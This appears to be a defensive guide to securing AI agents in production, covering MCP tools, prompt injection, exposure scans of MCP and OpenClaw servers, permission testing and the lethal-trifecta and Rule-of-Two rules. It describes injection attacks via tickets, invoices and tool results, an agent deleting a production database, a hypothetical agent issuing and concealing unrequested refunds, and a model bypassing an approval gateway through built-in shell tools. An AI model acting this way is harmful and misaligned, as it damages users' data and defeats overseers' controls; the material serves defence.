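# Securing AI agents in production: assessing exposure, learning from incidents, and why demonstrations understate risk

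## What changes when an AI agent goes into production

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is a function that does something such as run a shell command, query a database, send an email or make a payment. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of agents, including coding agents that run shell commands, assistants that manage a person's mail, browser agents that fill in online forms and wallet agents that approve cryptocurrency transfers. An agent is in production once it does this work for real users, on live data, with credentials that other systems accept. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a program uses to prove it may access a database, a mailbox or a payment service.

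On the podcast SE Radio, Max Corbridge, who heads the agent-security company Secure Agentics, used a flight booking to explain how an agent differs from a chatbot. A chatbot can look at flights from London to Zurich, but an agent that has to book one needs access to a flight-search service and to the customer's bank. If the chatbot gets the date wrong, the traveller may notice before paying, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake will already have bought the wrong ticket.

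The running example is an invented company whose support agent handles 2,000 conversations a day. The agent reads customers' tickets, queries a database of 80,000 customers, issues refunds of up to $200 and sends email.

### One run, step by step

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. The software around the model, which *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) calls the scaffold, combines her ticket with the company's standing instructions and a description of each tool into one text. The model processes that text and requests a tool to look up her latest order. The scaffold looks up the order with the company's database credential and adds the result to the text. On the second pass, the model requests a refund of $38. The payment service confirms the refund, the scaffold adds the confirmation to the text, and on the third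 pass the model requests an email to the customer. On the fourth pass, the model makes no more requests, and the run ends.

Shahriar and colleagues divide the same loop into more stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some of them. The kettle run, for example, has no separate planning stage, in which an agent splits the goal into ordered sub-tasks, and no reflection stage, in which it evaluates its output before finishing. Many agents also have a memory that outlasts a single run, ranging from a record of the current conversation to a store the agent reads and writes over time.

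The model never accesses the database directly. It produces a request that ordinary code can execute or refuse. For example, a refund tool can reject every amount above $200, whatever the model writes. But each result becomes part of the text the model uses for its next decision. If the lookup returns a different customer with the same name, the refund and the email also go to the wrong person, and each later step looks correct given the one before. The same ticket also doesn't always produce the same run. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent incident depends on a model's decision, which can change from one run to the next.

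### Tools from other parties

A company can write its agent's tools itself, but many agents also load tools that other parties publish. They do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools on a server. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connection that every new data source used to need, and the MCP project compares it to a USB-C port.

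Suppose the support agent tracks parcels through a courier's MCP server. The client, which is the agent's side of the connection, requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and required input format. The model picks the tracking tool, the client sends the call with the parcel number, the server returns a result, and the client passes it to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that covers tools, sets out this sequence. It describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person choosing. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but lets application developers decide how users interact with the tools. It also allows the list of tools to change over time, so a company that approves the courier's server in March may be connected to different tools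 in June.

Servers can attach annotations to a tool, for instance marking it as read-only or potentially destructive. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in March that these annotations are hints and enforce nothing, so a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive by default, but the maintainers concede that many servers omit annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they follow this default.

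In July the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads measure use only loosely, because one team can download a kit many times and a download may not lead to a running agent.

### What enters the loop from outside

The scaffold uses credentials when it executes a call. These usually belong to someone else, so the agent works with delegated permissions. For example, the support agent issues refunds with the finance department's payment key, so the payment service receives a valid request from finance, whatever ticket prompted it. Permissions can also spread further than anyone intended. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a coding assistant whose powerful access token leaks, during a handoff, to an agent that should have had little authority. An outsider who can send requests to the weaker agent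 can then use it to expose or delete a private code repository. Security engineers call a program that can be misused in this way a confused deputy.

The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. For the support agent, that could mean read access to the record of the customer whose ticket is open, instead of permanent access to all 80,000 records. Corbridge put least privilege first when he ranked defences for SE Radio. The security community OWASP has added a principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as granting only the minimum autonomy for safe, bounded tasks. Least privilege doesn't ensure least agency, because an agent with narrow permissions may still use them without asking anyone.

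Untrusted text reaches the agent through the ticket and every tool result. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that an agent treats as an instruction. It is direct when an attacker addresses the agent, for example when a customer types into the support chat that the refund policy no longer applies. It is indirect when the text arrives in a page, email, file or tool output, for example when an attached invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the account history to another address.

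The loop is vulnerable because the company's instructions, the ticket and the courier's reply all reach the model as text, and the MCP maintainers state that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded in a web page or an email. Corbridge compared this with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input inserts commands into a database query. He argued that defenders can build rules around SQL because it has a defined syntax, whereas an attacker can phrase the same request to a model in many ways or in another language. He also said that in years of testing he had not met an AI system he could not inject, though this is one practitioner's recollection and his company works on the problem. It is easier to check that a chatbot has one input to guard, while an agent may take in text from MCP servers, databases, emails, documents and other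 agents.

Giving an agent tools often means running other people's software. An untrusted component is a tool, package, skill (a bundle of instructions and code that extends an agent) or server that was malicious when someone installed it or that changed after approval. The courier's server would become one if, after an update, it began copying customers' addresses to a third party. An attacker would not need to trick the agent with clever text, because the agent already sends the server those addresses to track parcels.

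Assessing each tool separately can mislead. The MCP maintainers describe risk as a property of the whole session. The support agent's database lookup discloses nothing to outsiders by itself. But if the agent also reads tickets written by strangers and can send email, a stranger's ticket could cause it to send a customer's data outside the company.

### A demonstration beside a deployment

A demonstration can use the same model, tools and loop as the later deployment, but what surrounds the loop is different, as the support agent example shows.

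| | Demonstration | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | A few dozen tickets, chosen by the developers | 2,000 conversations a day |
| Data | Sample records | Records of 80,000 customers |
| Permissions | A test database and a dummy payment account | Live records, refunds of up to $200, real email |
| Who can send input | The developers | Anyone who can open a ticket |
| Supervision | Someone watches every step | Staff see a sample, and whatever customers complain about |
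| What can be undone | Developers reset the test environment | Staff may recover a refund, but cannot recall an email |

The number of runs matters even if everything else stays the same. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand would probably not appear in the demonstration but would occur about twice a day in the deployment. The change in who can send input, listed in the table, affects what a demonstration can show. Developers who write sensible tickets learn whether the agent can do the job, but little about how it would handle a ticket from someone who wants it to do something else.

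Supervision is what companies most easily change without noticing. Shahriar and colleagues grade autonomy in four levels. A Level 0 system only recommends, a Level 1 copilot assists a human operator, a Level 2 system carries out parts of a workflow but needs approval at critical points, and a Level 3 system plans and acts with little or no human approval. The levels describe a system's authority, not its ability, so the same model can be used in a copilot and an autonomous agent. If an employee approves each refund in the demonstration and the company removes that step at launch, the agent moves from Level 2 to Level 3 without any change to the model.

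Corbridge recommends human approval for irreversible actions but admits that it does not scale. At one minute per conversation, reviewing the support agent's work would take about 33 hours of labour a day. A company will want to limit human review to the few actions it cannot reverse, which requires identifying them beforehand.

### Three routes to harm

An agent can err unprompted, an attacker can misdirect it, or a person can act on its wrong output.

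In a no-attacker incident, an agent causes harm even though nobody has tried to mislead it. For example, a customer support agent might refund the wrong customer or send one customer's order history to another. The best-known case is probably from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of the company SaaStr. Wang and colleagues find that in such incidents the agent often does what it was asked to do but misses an ordinary hazard, a feature of the environment that makes an ordinary action harmful.

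An attacker can misdirect the agent through prompt injection or an untrusted component. The agent may use the same tools and permissions, and do the same damage, as when it makes a mistake on its own, but the attacker chooses the outcome and can try again after a failure.

The remaining route runs through a person. The support agent tells an employee that it has checked a supplier's new bank details, and the employee makes the payment. The agent moved no money. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, give such cases a label of their own and keep them apart from cases in which the agent acted. They also record separately whether there was an adversary, and they have a further label for cases in which the AI system was itself the target, such as an exposed server. (Their employer sells agent-security products, which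 they disclose as a conflict of interest.)

A single attack can combine these routes. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an attacker plants a false entry in an agent's memory, the agent reports that a fraudulent payment has met the policy requirements, and a finance employee approves it.

The distinction matters most when a team picks defences. Wang and colleagues observe that defences against prompt injection look for injected instructions, which are absent from incidents with no attacker. Least privilege limits the damage from both unprompted errors and attacks, because it restricts what the agent can do, whatever the reason. It helps much less with the employee who has the supplier's bank details, because she makes the payment with her own permissions.

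### The OWASP categories

Security teams need common names for these failures, and the most prominent set comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP is an online community led by a nonprofit foundation, and Microsoft describes its Top 10 lists as a common baseline in security programmes. OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the work, offered the list as a shared language in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The short definitions below follow the rules Kumar and colleagues use to sort incidents into these categories, and the examples concern the invented support agent.

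| Code | Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent's aim or actions | A hidden line in an invoice turns a summary into a data leak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions | It refunds one order twice |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Abuse of credentials, roles or inherited permissions | A customer obtains another customer's record through the agent's database key |
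| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A hostile or altered tool, package, model or server | The courier's server starts copying addresses |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs where none should | None until the company adds a tool that runs code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored text affects later decisions | A false note, "always refund this customer", stays in memory |
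| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None until a second agent, say for fraud checks, sends it messages |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A fault spreads beyond its origin | A mistaken fraud flag also blocks the customer in billing and shipping |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful action | An employee pays a supplier because the agent reported a check |
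| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended role | It issues refunds that nobody requested and conceals them |

The categories overlap heavily. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 codes to the 451 records within the list's scope, an average of just over two per record. For example, the launch post lists the Replit deletion under Rogue Agents, though Tool Misuse seems to fit at least as well. The category also doesn't show which route the harm took, since a double refund is Tool Misuse whether the agent made a mistake or a fraudster persuaded it to pay again.

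A high rank on an OWASP list does not show how often incidents occur either. In August 2026 OWASP updated its separate list for language-model applications, and practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that the number of recorded incidents nevertheless remained relatively low.

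## Finding the agents an organisation runs and what outsiders can reach

A security team can't restrict or monitor an agent it doesn't know about. The company in the running example knows about its support agent because a project team built and launched it. It may not know that a developer connected a coding agent to the same customer database last month, or that the vendor of its helpdesk software has added an assistant that reads every ticket. The security team therefore needs an inventory of agents. It can then check their external exposure, meaning what a stranger can reach over the network without being granted access.

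### Building the inventory

Agents leave traces in at least six places, but none of the six shows all of them.

| Where to look | What turns up | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Access grants in the identity system | Applications that staff have allowed to read mail, files or calendars | Agents that use a pasted password or key |
| API keys and the bills for them | Keys for model providers and for the systems that agents act on | Keys that staff pay for privately |
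| Outbound traffic | Machines that contact model providers or outside MCP servers | Laptops off the company network |
| Developer machines | Installed agents, and configuration files that list their MCP servers | Personal devices |
| Cloud workloads | Containers and functions that run agents or MCP servers | Cloud accounts outside the company's billing |
| Purchased software | Assistant features that a vendor or administrator has switched on | Agents that the vendor runs on its own side |

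The support agent should appear several times, as a cloud workload, as a database credential and as traffic to the model provider and the courier's server. The team merges these traces into one entry by matching the credential or the machine. If a trace fits no entry, such as a laptop that contacts a model provider all night, someone should call the machine's owner.

Unregistered agents are easy to miss because nobody has to ask permission to start one. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes employees who experiment, developers who test and suppliers who adopt tools without a formal review. OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that takes instructions through chat apps and can act on its owner's mail, calendar and files. Cruz notes in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that people install it on old laptops or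 on servers that rent for $5, so the IT department sees no purchase order. An agent may also work under an employee's login, so that the logs show only the employee's name. Many MCP servers run as a local process beside the agent and open no port to the internet. Scans from outside cannot detect these servers, and *Exposed by Design*, Padilla's (2026) study of public MCP servers, suggests that they may be the majority.

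Jeremy Turner of SecurityScorecard compares installing such an agent with hiring somebody and giving them access to whatever is on the machine. An inventory entry should therefore cover roughly what a company knows about an employee:

- the person responsible for the agent, and its purpose
- where it runs, and which software version
- the credentials it holds and the systems they open (what they permit in detail takes a separate assessment)
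- its tools and MCP servers, and who operates each server
- who can send it text, and which actions it takes without approval
- whether outsiders can reach it, and when someone last checked

Organisations need to recheck who operates the outside servers their agents connect to. Ox Security, a software-security company, examined 15,465 server listings in three public registries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*. Of the 5,095 distinct hostnames, more than 2% no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. Anyone who buys one of these hostnames can impersonate the old server to every agent that still connects to it.

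### How a scan finds an MCP server

Companies such as Shodan and Censys continually contact public internet addresses and store the replies in searchable databases. Knostic, an AI-security company, searched Shodan for MCP servers using more than 100 filters, including the protocol's name, common paths such as /mcp and typical server software. Because such filters return many false matches, Knostic's script sent each candidate an "initialize" request, which MCP clients use to open a session, and checked that the reply had the right format. If the main address gave no valid reply, the script tried other common paths. Knostic found 1,862 servers this way and selected 119 for manual checks. All 119 listed their tools without requiring credentials, though Knostic did not call any of the tools.

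The confirmation step removes most candidates. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidates from two search engines, and only 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Two researchers then reviewed 100 of those by hand and found one false positive.

A read-only listing of a server's tools proves that the server is reachable and saves an attacker from having to guess which tools it offers. It does not prove that a tool works, that the tool gives access to real data, or that the server would accept a call from an outsider.

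Wiz, a cloud-security company, went further in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* by also calling some tools. It found MCP in 80% of cloud environments. About one in six of those, or roughly 13% of all environments, exposed at least one MCP server to the internet. About 70% of the exposed servers gave an anonymous caller their full tool list, about 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% exposed a sensitive system. One server returned a named person's retirement balance without a login. Wiz did not test tools that write or delete, to avoid doing damage, so we can infer little from these percentages about how many servers would let a stranger change records.

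### The Censys count

The most widely used count comes from Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*. By 28 April 2026 Censys had found 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses, and by 6 May its dataset contained over 21,000. Censys had started collecting only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from a new scanner finding services that already existed. The 12,520 services also represent a smaller number of organisations, since one address hosted 177 of them and 42.6% of all services had the same set of tools as at least one other.

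Censys put 687 services in a category called system control, which covers running commands, managing processes and similar functions. It assigned categories by matching tool names against text patterns and, like Knostic, never called a tool. About 90 servers offered a tool with an explicit name such as "run_command" or "shell_exec". Some of these servers may be abandoned experiments, and others may require a token when someone calls the tool.

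The most alarming entry was named "prod-corp-mcp-server". It listed a production database configuration and what looked like numerous API keys across 18 hosts. Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot (a decoy set up to observe attackers) or an invented test deployment, because none of the data appeared genuine. An automated count includes such decoys unless someone inspects the entries.

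Even the protocol version reported by a scan can mislead. Censys reported that 89.4% of MCP services used the March 2025 version, whereas Wiz reported that nearly all the servers it found still used the original November 2024 version. In the MCP handshake, the client proposes a version, and a server that supports it replies with the same one. Each company may therefore have measured mainly which version its own scanner proposed, so neither figure is good evidence of whether operators have updated their servers.

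### Why the OpenClaw counts differ

OpenClaw became popular in the last week of January 2026, under its two earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. Censys reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of instances reachable from the internet rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week. SecurityScorecard soon reported 40,214 (Techzine, *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*), and then more than 135,000 (*More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies AI agents, cites a count of about 500,000 from late March.

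| Counted by | When | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | Title of the control page | 21,639 instances |
| SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | Start of its investigation | Title of the control page | 24,034 instances |
| SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | End of its investigation | Icon of the control page | 40,214 instances on 28,663 addresses |
| Bitsight, in Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Daily scans of the default port, added up | Over 30,000 distinct instances |

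The software was spreading so quickly that counts taken a few days apart describe different populations. The counts also used different methods. Censys searched for page titles with the two older names, so it would have missed any page that already carried the new one. SecurityScorecard's title search gave a number close to Censys's. The later count of 40,214 identified instances by icon instead of title. Techzine describes the rise as growth during the investigation, but because the method changed, it's unclear how much of the rise came from new installations. Bitsight looked only at port 18789, OpenClaw's default, and would miss an instance running on an ordinary web port.

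The totals also depend on what is counted. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances shared 28,663 addresses, and only 23,505 of them showed an active control panel. Bitsight's total is cumulative, so it includes instances that ran for one day and disappeared. Turner attributes the continued growth in SecurityScorecard's count to adoption, which is plausible, but a longer scan also finds more of the instances that were there from the start.

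The larger totals are a poor guide to how many machines an attacker could take over. SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 of its 40,214 instances as open to remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs on the machine. *ASTELD* reports more than 15,000 such instances for late March. If both figures are roughly right, the number of exposed instances grew about twelvefold while the number open to takeover grew by less than a fifth.

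### Reachable, unauthenticated, exploitable, exploited

Reports about exposed agents often merge four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | A stranger's request gets an answer | A valid reply to the opening request |
| Unauthenticated | The server carries out a stranger's request without credentials | A harmless call that succeeds without a login |
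| Exploitable | A stranger could cause harm | A safe reproduction, or a vulnerable version in a setting where the flaw works |
| Exploited | Someone did | Logs, stolen data or a victim's report |

Most of the OpenClaw instances that Censys found were reachable but still required a token, and the protection this gives depends on how strong the token is. Cruz describes owners who want to use the assistant from anywhere, so they rent a server and switch off safeguards until the connection works. OpenClaw requires a password or token for remote connections, but it accepted the single letter "a".

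Press reports most visibly confuse finding a server with showing that it requires no authentication. Knostic found 1,862 servers and checked 119, but Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* reported that all 1,862 required no authentication. Researchers also treat a lack of OAuth, the standard login method in MCP, as a lack of authentication. Padilla found that 91.8% of the servers he tested lacked OAuth, and later in the same paper calls this a rate of unauthenticated servers, but a server without OAuth can still require an API key. Padilla reports the share of servers that offered tools without any credential for only one scan, where it was 23% (106 of 464).

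Other estimates of that share are higher. Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work at Fudan University, put it at 40.55% of the 7,973 servers they studied. Aleinikov (2026) gives 53% of 8,774 in a personal blog post, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*. The Fudan figure deserves the most weight because the researchers publish their method, checked a sample by hand and don't sell a scanner.

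An unauthenticated server may contain nothing of value. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations. But one was an internal customer-relations system that let anyone query over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Servers that require authentication can also be insecure. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one flaw in their login process. They could only test servers that let new clients register automatically, so the result may not hold for more tightly controlled ones.

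Attackers can exploit a service that they cannot reach directly. One OpenClaw flaw, which the developers fixed on 29 January, let a malicious link steal the owner's token when the owner clicked it. The attack worked even on assistants that accepted only local connections, because the owner's browser made the connection.

Estimates of how many reachable instances are exploitable vary even when they come from one company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that 63% of the deployments SecurityScorecard observed were vulnerable, while the company's blog gave 35.4%. The evidence that some instances were exploitable is firmer. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, records that in January a researcher found hundreds of open control interfaces, read credentials for connected applications and gained full control inside the container where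 the assistant ran. The researcher was demonstrating a weakness, so the case does not show that criminals had used it.

None of these scans provides much evidence of exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that exploitation was already occurring, based on SecurityScorecard linking 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches. That link does not show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

Honeypots show that outsiders do try to reach AI services. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) ran a decoy that imitated AI services, including an MCP endpoint, for eight weeks from May to July. The first probes arrived within hours, and the decoy recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most of those addresses sent only one request, and many belonged to known scanning services. But three sources sent 601 requests containing code that would have collected cloud credentials from a real server.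 The decoy didn't execute the code. Hammouchi and Lenzini stress that one decoy over a short period can't support claims about attacks in general.

### From flagged code to confirmed flaws

Researchers can also look for exploitable servers by reading their source code. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined about 19,000 public MCP repositories for the security company Trend Micro. They didn't count missing authentication as a vulnerability, because most MCP servers have no authentication.

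An AI agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities, and a second pass to remove hallucinations left just over 15,000. The researchers drew 2,287 of these at random and gave them to an agent built on a different model, which kept 438. They reviewed the 438 by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample. The most common type of rejected finding ignored context, such as a warning that an attacker could write to a database when the server openly offered that function to every user. Among the confirmed flaws, 26% let an attacker insert database commands, 22.5% allowed remote code execution and 19% gave access to files outside the intended folder.

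Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, contain an exploitable vulnerability. The upper end allows for real flaws among the 1,849 findings that the last agent discarded and nobody reviewed. However, the 4.1% used in the calculation is a share of findings, and the researchers multiply it by the number of repositories. Applied to the 15,000 findings from which they drew the sample, it gives about 610 vulnerabilities, and fewer affected repositories if some contain several. The true share of affected repositories could therefore be below 3.1%, unless the agents missed many vulnerabilities. The estimate also doesn't measure how many running systems are vulnerable, since the code in a repository may run on thousands of machines or on none.

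The 4.1% figure is more useful as a warning about automated scanners. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% of MCP servers as risky and the researchers judged those signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A team that receives a list of hundreds of flagged servers should expect to discard most of it, but not all, because even well-known software can be vulnerable. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes a review of about 300 official MCP servers that found vulnerabilities in three widely used projects, one with the maximum severity score of 10.

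### Checking the organisation's own addresses

An organisation can find out things about its own servers that an outside scanner can't, because it can ask the owner, call a tool safely and read the logs. It should start the check from a connection outside the company network.

1. List every public address and hostname, including those in cloud accounts and on small rented servers. Censys could reach 38.5% of services only by hostname, so a list of addresses is not enough.
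2. Look for open web ports and for the default ports of known agents. SecurityScorecard advises companies to block port 18789 at the network boundary and watch for unusual outbound traffic from workstations, according to HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*. The block helps, but it won't stop an assistant that its owner has put on an ordinary web port.
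3. Send the MCP opening request to each web service, at the main address and at common paths, and request the tool list without credentials.
4. With the owner's agreement, call one harmless read-only tool, first without credentials and then with a made-up token. Padilla found servers whose tokens were predictable or empty. Test tools that write or delete on a copy.
5. Search the logs for calls from unknown addresses. A clean log proves little, because, as Wiz points out, the system behind the server sees the usual credential and a well-formed request whoever is calling.
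6. Match each result to the inventory, and create an entry for anything that has none.

The results can then be ranked by what the team has established about each server, rather than by how dangerous its tool names sound.

| Priority | What the team found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs that a stranger has used the server | Treat it as an incident |
| 2 | A stranger can get real data, change records or run commands | Take it offline the same day |
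| 3 | The server lists powerful tools to strangers, and nobody has tested them | Block outside access until someone has |
| 4 | The server requires a login, but has a weak token or outdated software | Replace the token and update |
| 5 | The server refuses strangers' calls, or holds only sample data | Confirm the owner and whether it needs to be public |

Outdated software moves up to the second priority if its flaw lets an attacker in without logging in. Within each priority, the server whose credentials give access to the most important systems comes first.

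Suppose the company with the support agent finds three servers. A developer's test server offers a tool called "run_command", but it runs in an empty container and a call to the tool fails. A second server, named "report-helper", returns customers' order histories to anyone who sends a request. The support agent's own server lists its tools but rejects calls without a valid token. Ranking the servers by tool name would put the test server first, but "report-helper" is the one that needs attention that day.

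The team should repeat the check often, and whenever someone launches a new service. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later, so a monthly scan would miss many short-lived ones. The servers he rated critical disappeared less often (9 of 41). A server that disappears hasn't necessarily been fixed, since the same code can return at another address. The team should close an entry only when the owner confirms that the server has been fixed or shut down for good.

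## Working out what an agent could damage or disclose

The inventory lists each agent's credentials and the systems they open, but not what the agent could do there. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or send with the permissions it holds. A team that knows an agent's reach can work out a worst case without predicting whether the model will make a mistake or an attacker will succeed.

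OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses three measures. The "reachable surface" is roughly what the agent can reach. The "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible after security controls have acted. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something independent has to make another decision. If an employee has to approve every email the support agent writes, the most the agent can complete by email is a draft. It can still read customer records, however, and OpenAI warns that the data may leave by another permitted path.

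### Five questions about one agent

| Question | Support agent | Easily overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Who can put text before it? | Anyone who can open a ticket | Attachments, the courier's replies, notes saved from earlier runs |
| What can it read? | Records of 80,000 customers | Other tables that the same database key opens |
| What can it change or send? | Refunds of up to $200, email | Parcel lookups, which send data to the courier |
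| Which credentials does it inherit? | The database key, finance's payment key, a mailbox login | Other keys stored on the machine where it runs |
| Which actions can nobody undo? | Sent email | Refunds that the recipient has already spent |

The first question concerns everyone whose words reach the model, including a supplier whose invoice an employee asks the agent to summarise.

For the third question, a team should look for every way data could leave the company, including through tools not usually thought of as messaging tools. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that makes a web request can send out stolen data, even if it only loads an image. A link that the agent shows a user can also leak data once the user clicks it.

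The credentials an agent inherits depend partly on where it runs. An agent with a shell on a developer's laptop can use whatever keys the developer has left there, even if none of its listed tools needs them. OpenAI notes that the software connecting the model to its tools doesn't by itself isolate the agent from the machine.

OpenAI's version of the last question also covers outcomes that are costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards. A mistaken $38 refund is easy to reverse the same day, but the company probably won't get the money back if nobody notices for six months.

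### Testing the permissions actually granted

The team has to test the support agent's credentials because they may allow more than the design document states. The document may specify read-only access to the database, but the developer may have used an administrator's key during testing and never replaced it, or someone may have widened the role later for another project.

1. List what each live credential permits, using the database's own record of grants, the cloud role's policy and the scopes on the mail token.
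2. Set up a copy with sample data and identical permissions, and try one action just beyond each supposed limit. For the support agent, that means looking up a customer unconnected with the ticket, changing and deleting a record, refunding $201, refunding one order twice and emailing an unrelated address.
3. Try the same actions without the agent's official tools, from the machine where it runs.
4. Check the result in the database, payment account or mailbox, because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong.
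5. Repeat the test when a tool, credential or server changes.

If the agent declines to refund $201, the tester has only learned what the model did in that run. The tester should then send the request directly with the agent's credential, since only a rejection by the refund tool or the payment service shows that a limit exists.

The third step matters because a limit on one tool may leave another route open. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway he built to approve or refuse an agent's tool calls. He tested it with two agent systems whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model performed the sensitive action through those tools, bypassing the gateway.

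### Why combinations matter more than single permissions

Some permissions, such as database lookup and email, let an agent leak customer data only when combined. Different people often grant these permissions, and none of them has approved the combination. OpenAI recommends testing such combinations directly. It also gives the example of a shell with unrestricted network access, which can bypass controls on the agent's other tools.

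The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. A team can't study every pair in depth, so it needs a short rule for recognising the dangerous ones. The two best-known rules concern prompt injection.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private data and send it to the attacker. Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid having all three. One tool may supply several of them, so counting tools doesn't show whether an agent has the full combination. An email tool gives access to private messages, brings in text from strangers and may send replies. He also cites GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues written by anyone, open private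 code repositories and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change).

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) credits Willison's trifecta as one inspiration. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. If a task needs all three without starting a new session (a fresh context window), the agent shouldn't run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

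| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "Exposure to untrusted content" | [A] It can "process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Access | "Access to your private data" | [B] It can have "access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| Effect | It can communicate externally in a way that could serve to steal the data | [C] It can "change state or communicate externally" |
| Harm addressed | An attacker steals private data | The most severe consequences of prompt injection |

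The difference in the last property matters for the support agent. Suppose the company removes email and every other way for the agent to send data out. The agent no longer has the full trifecta, but a stranger could still use a ticket to make it issue a refund. Under Meta's rule, the agent still has all three properties because a refund changes state.

To comply, the company has to remove or control one of the three properties. A support agent can't do its job if it reads messages only from trusted senders or has no access to customer data. The company therefore has to control [C], for example by having an employee approve refunds and outgoing email. Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. For example, the agent can browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

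### What the two rules miss

Neither rule measures the amount at stake. An agent that can refund $5 and one that can refund $5 million both have property [C]. The properties also need interpretation. An agent that reads strangers' messages and posts to the company's public account may hold no private data, yet an attacker could make it publish something damaging. It would then break Meta's rule only if the company counts the account as a sensitive system.

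Memory also complicates a rule that counts properties within a session. If the agent saves a note based on a stranger's ticket, that note may influence a later session with no other untrusted input. The team should treat saved notes as untrusted input unless it knows where they came from.

The largest gap is incidents that involve no attacker. The trifecta addresses theft, so it doesn't cover an agent that deletes a database by mistake. Meta states that its rule isn't sufficient protection against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. However, the accompanying diagram labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

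In one of Meta's own examples, an internal coding agent can access and change production systems with as little human intervention as possible. It complies with the rule because its developers filter out text from untrusted authors. But the agent could still run the wrong command without reading any untrusted text, and its permissions would allow that command to do serious damage.

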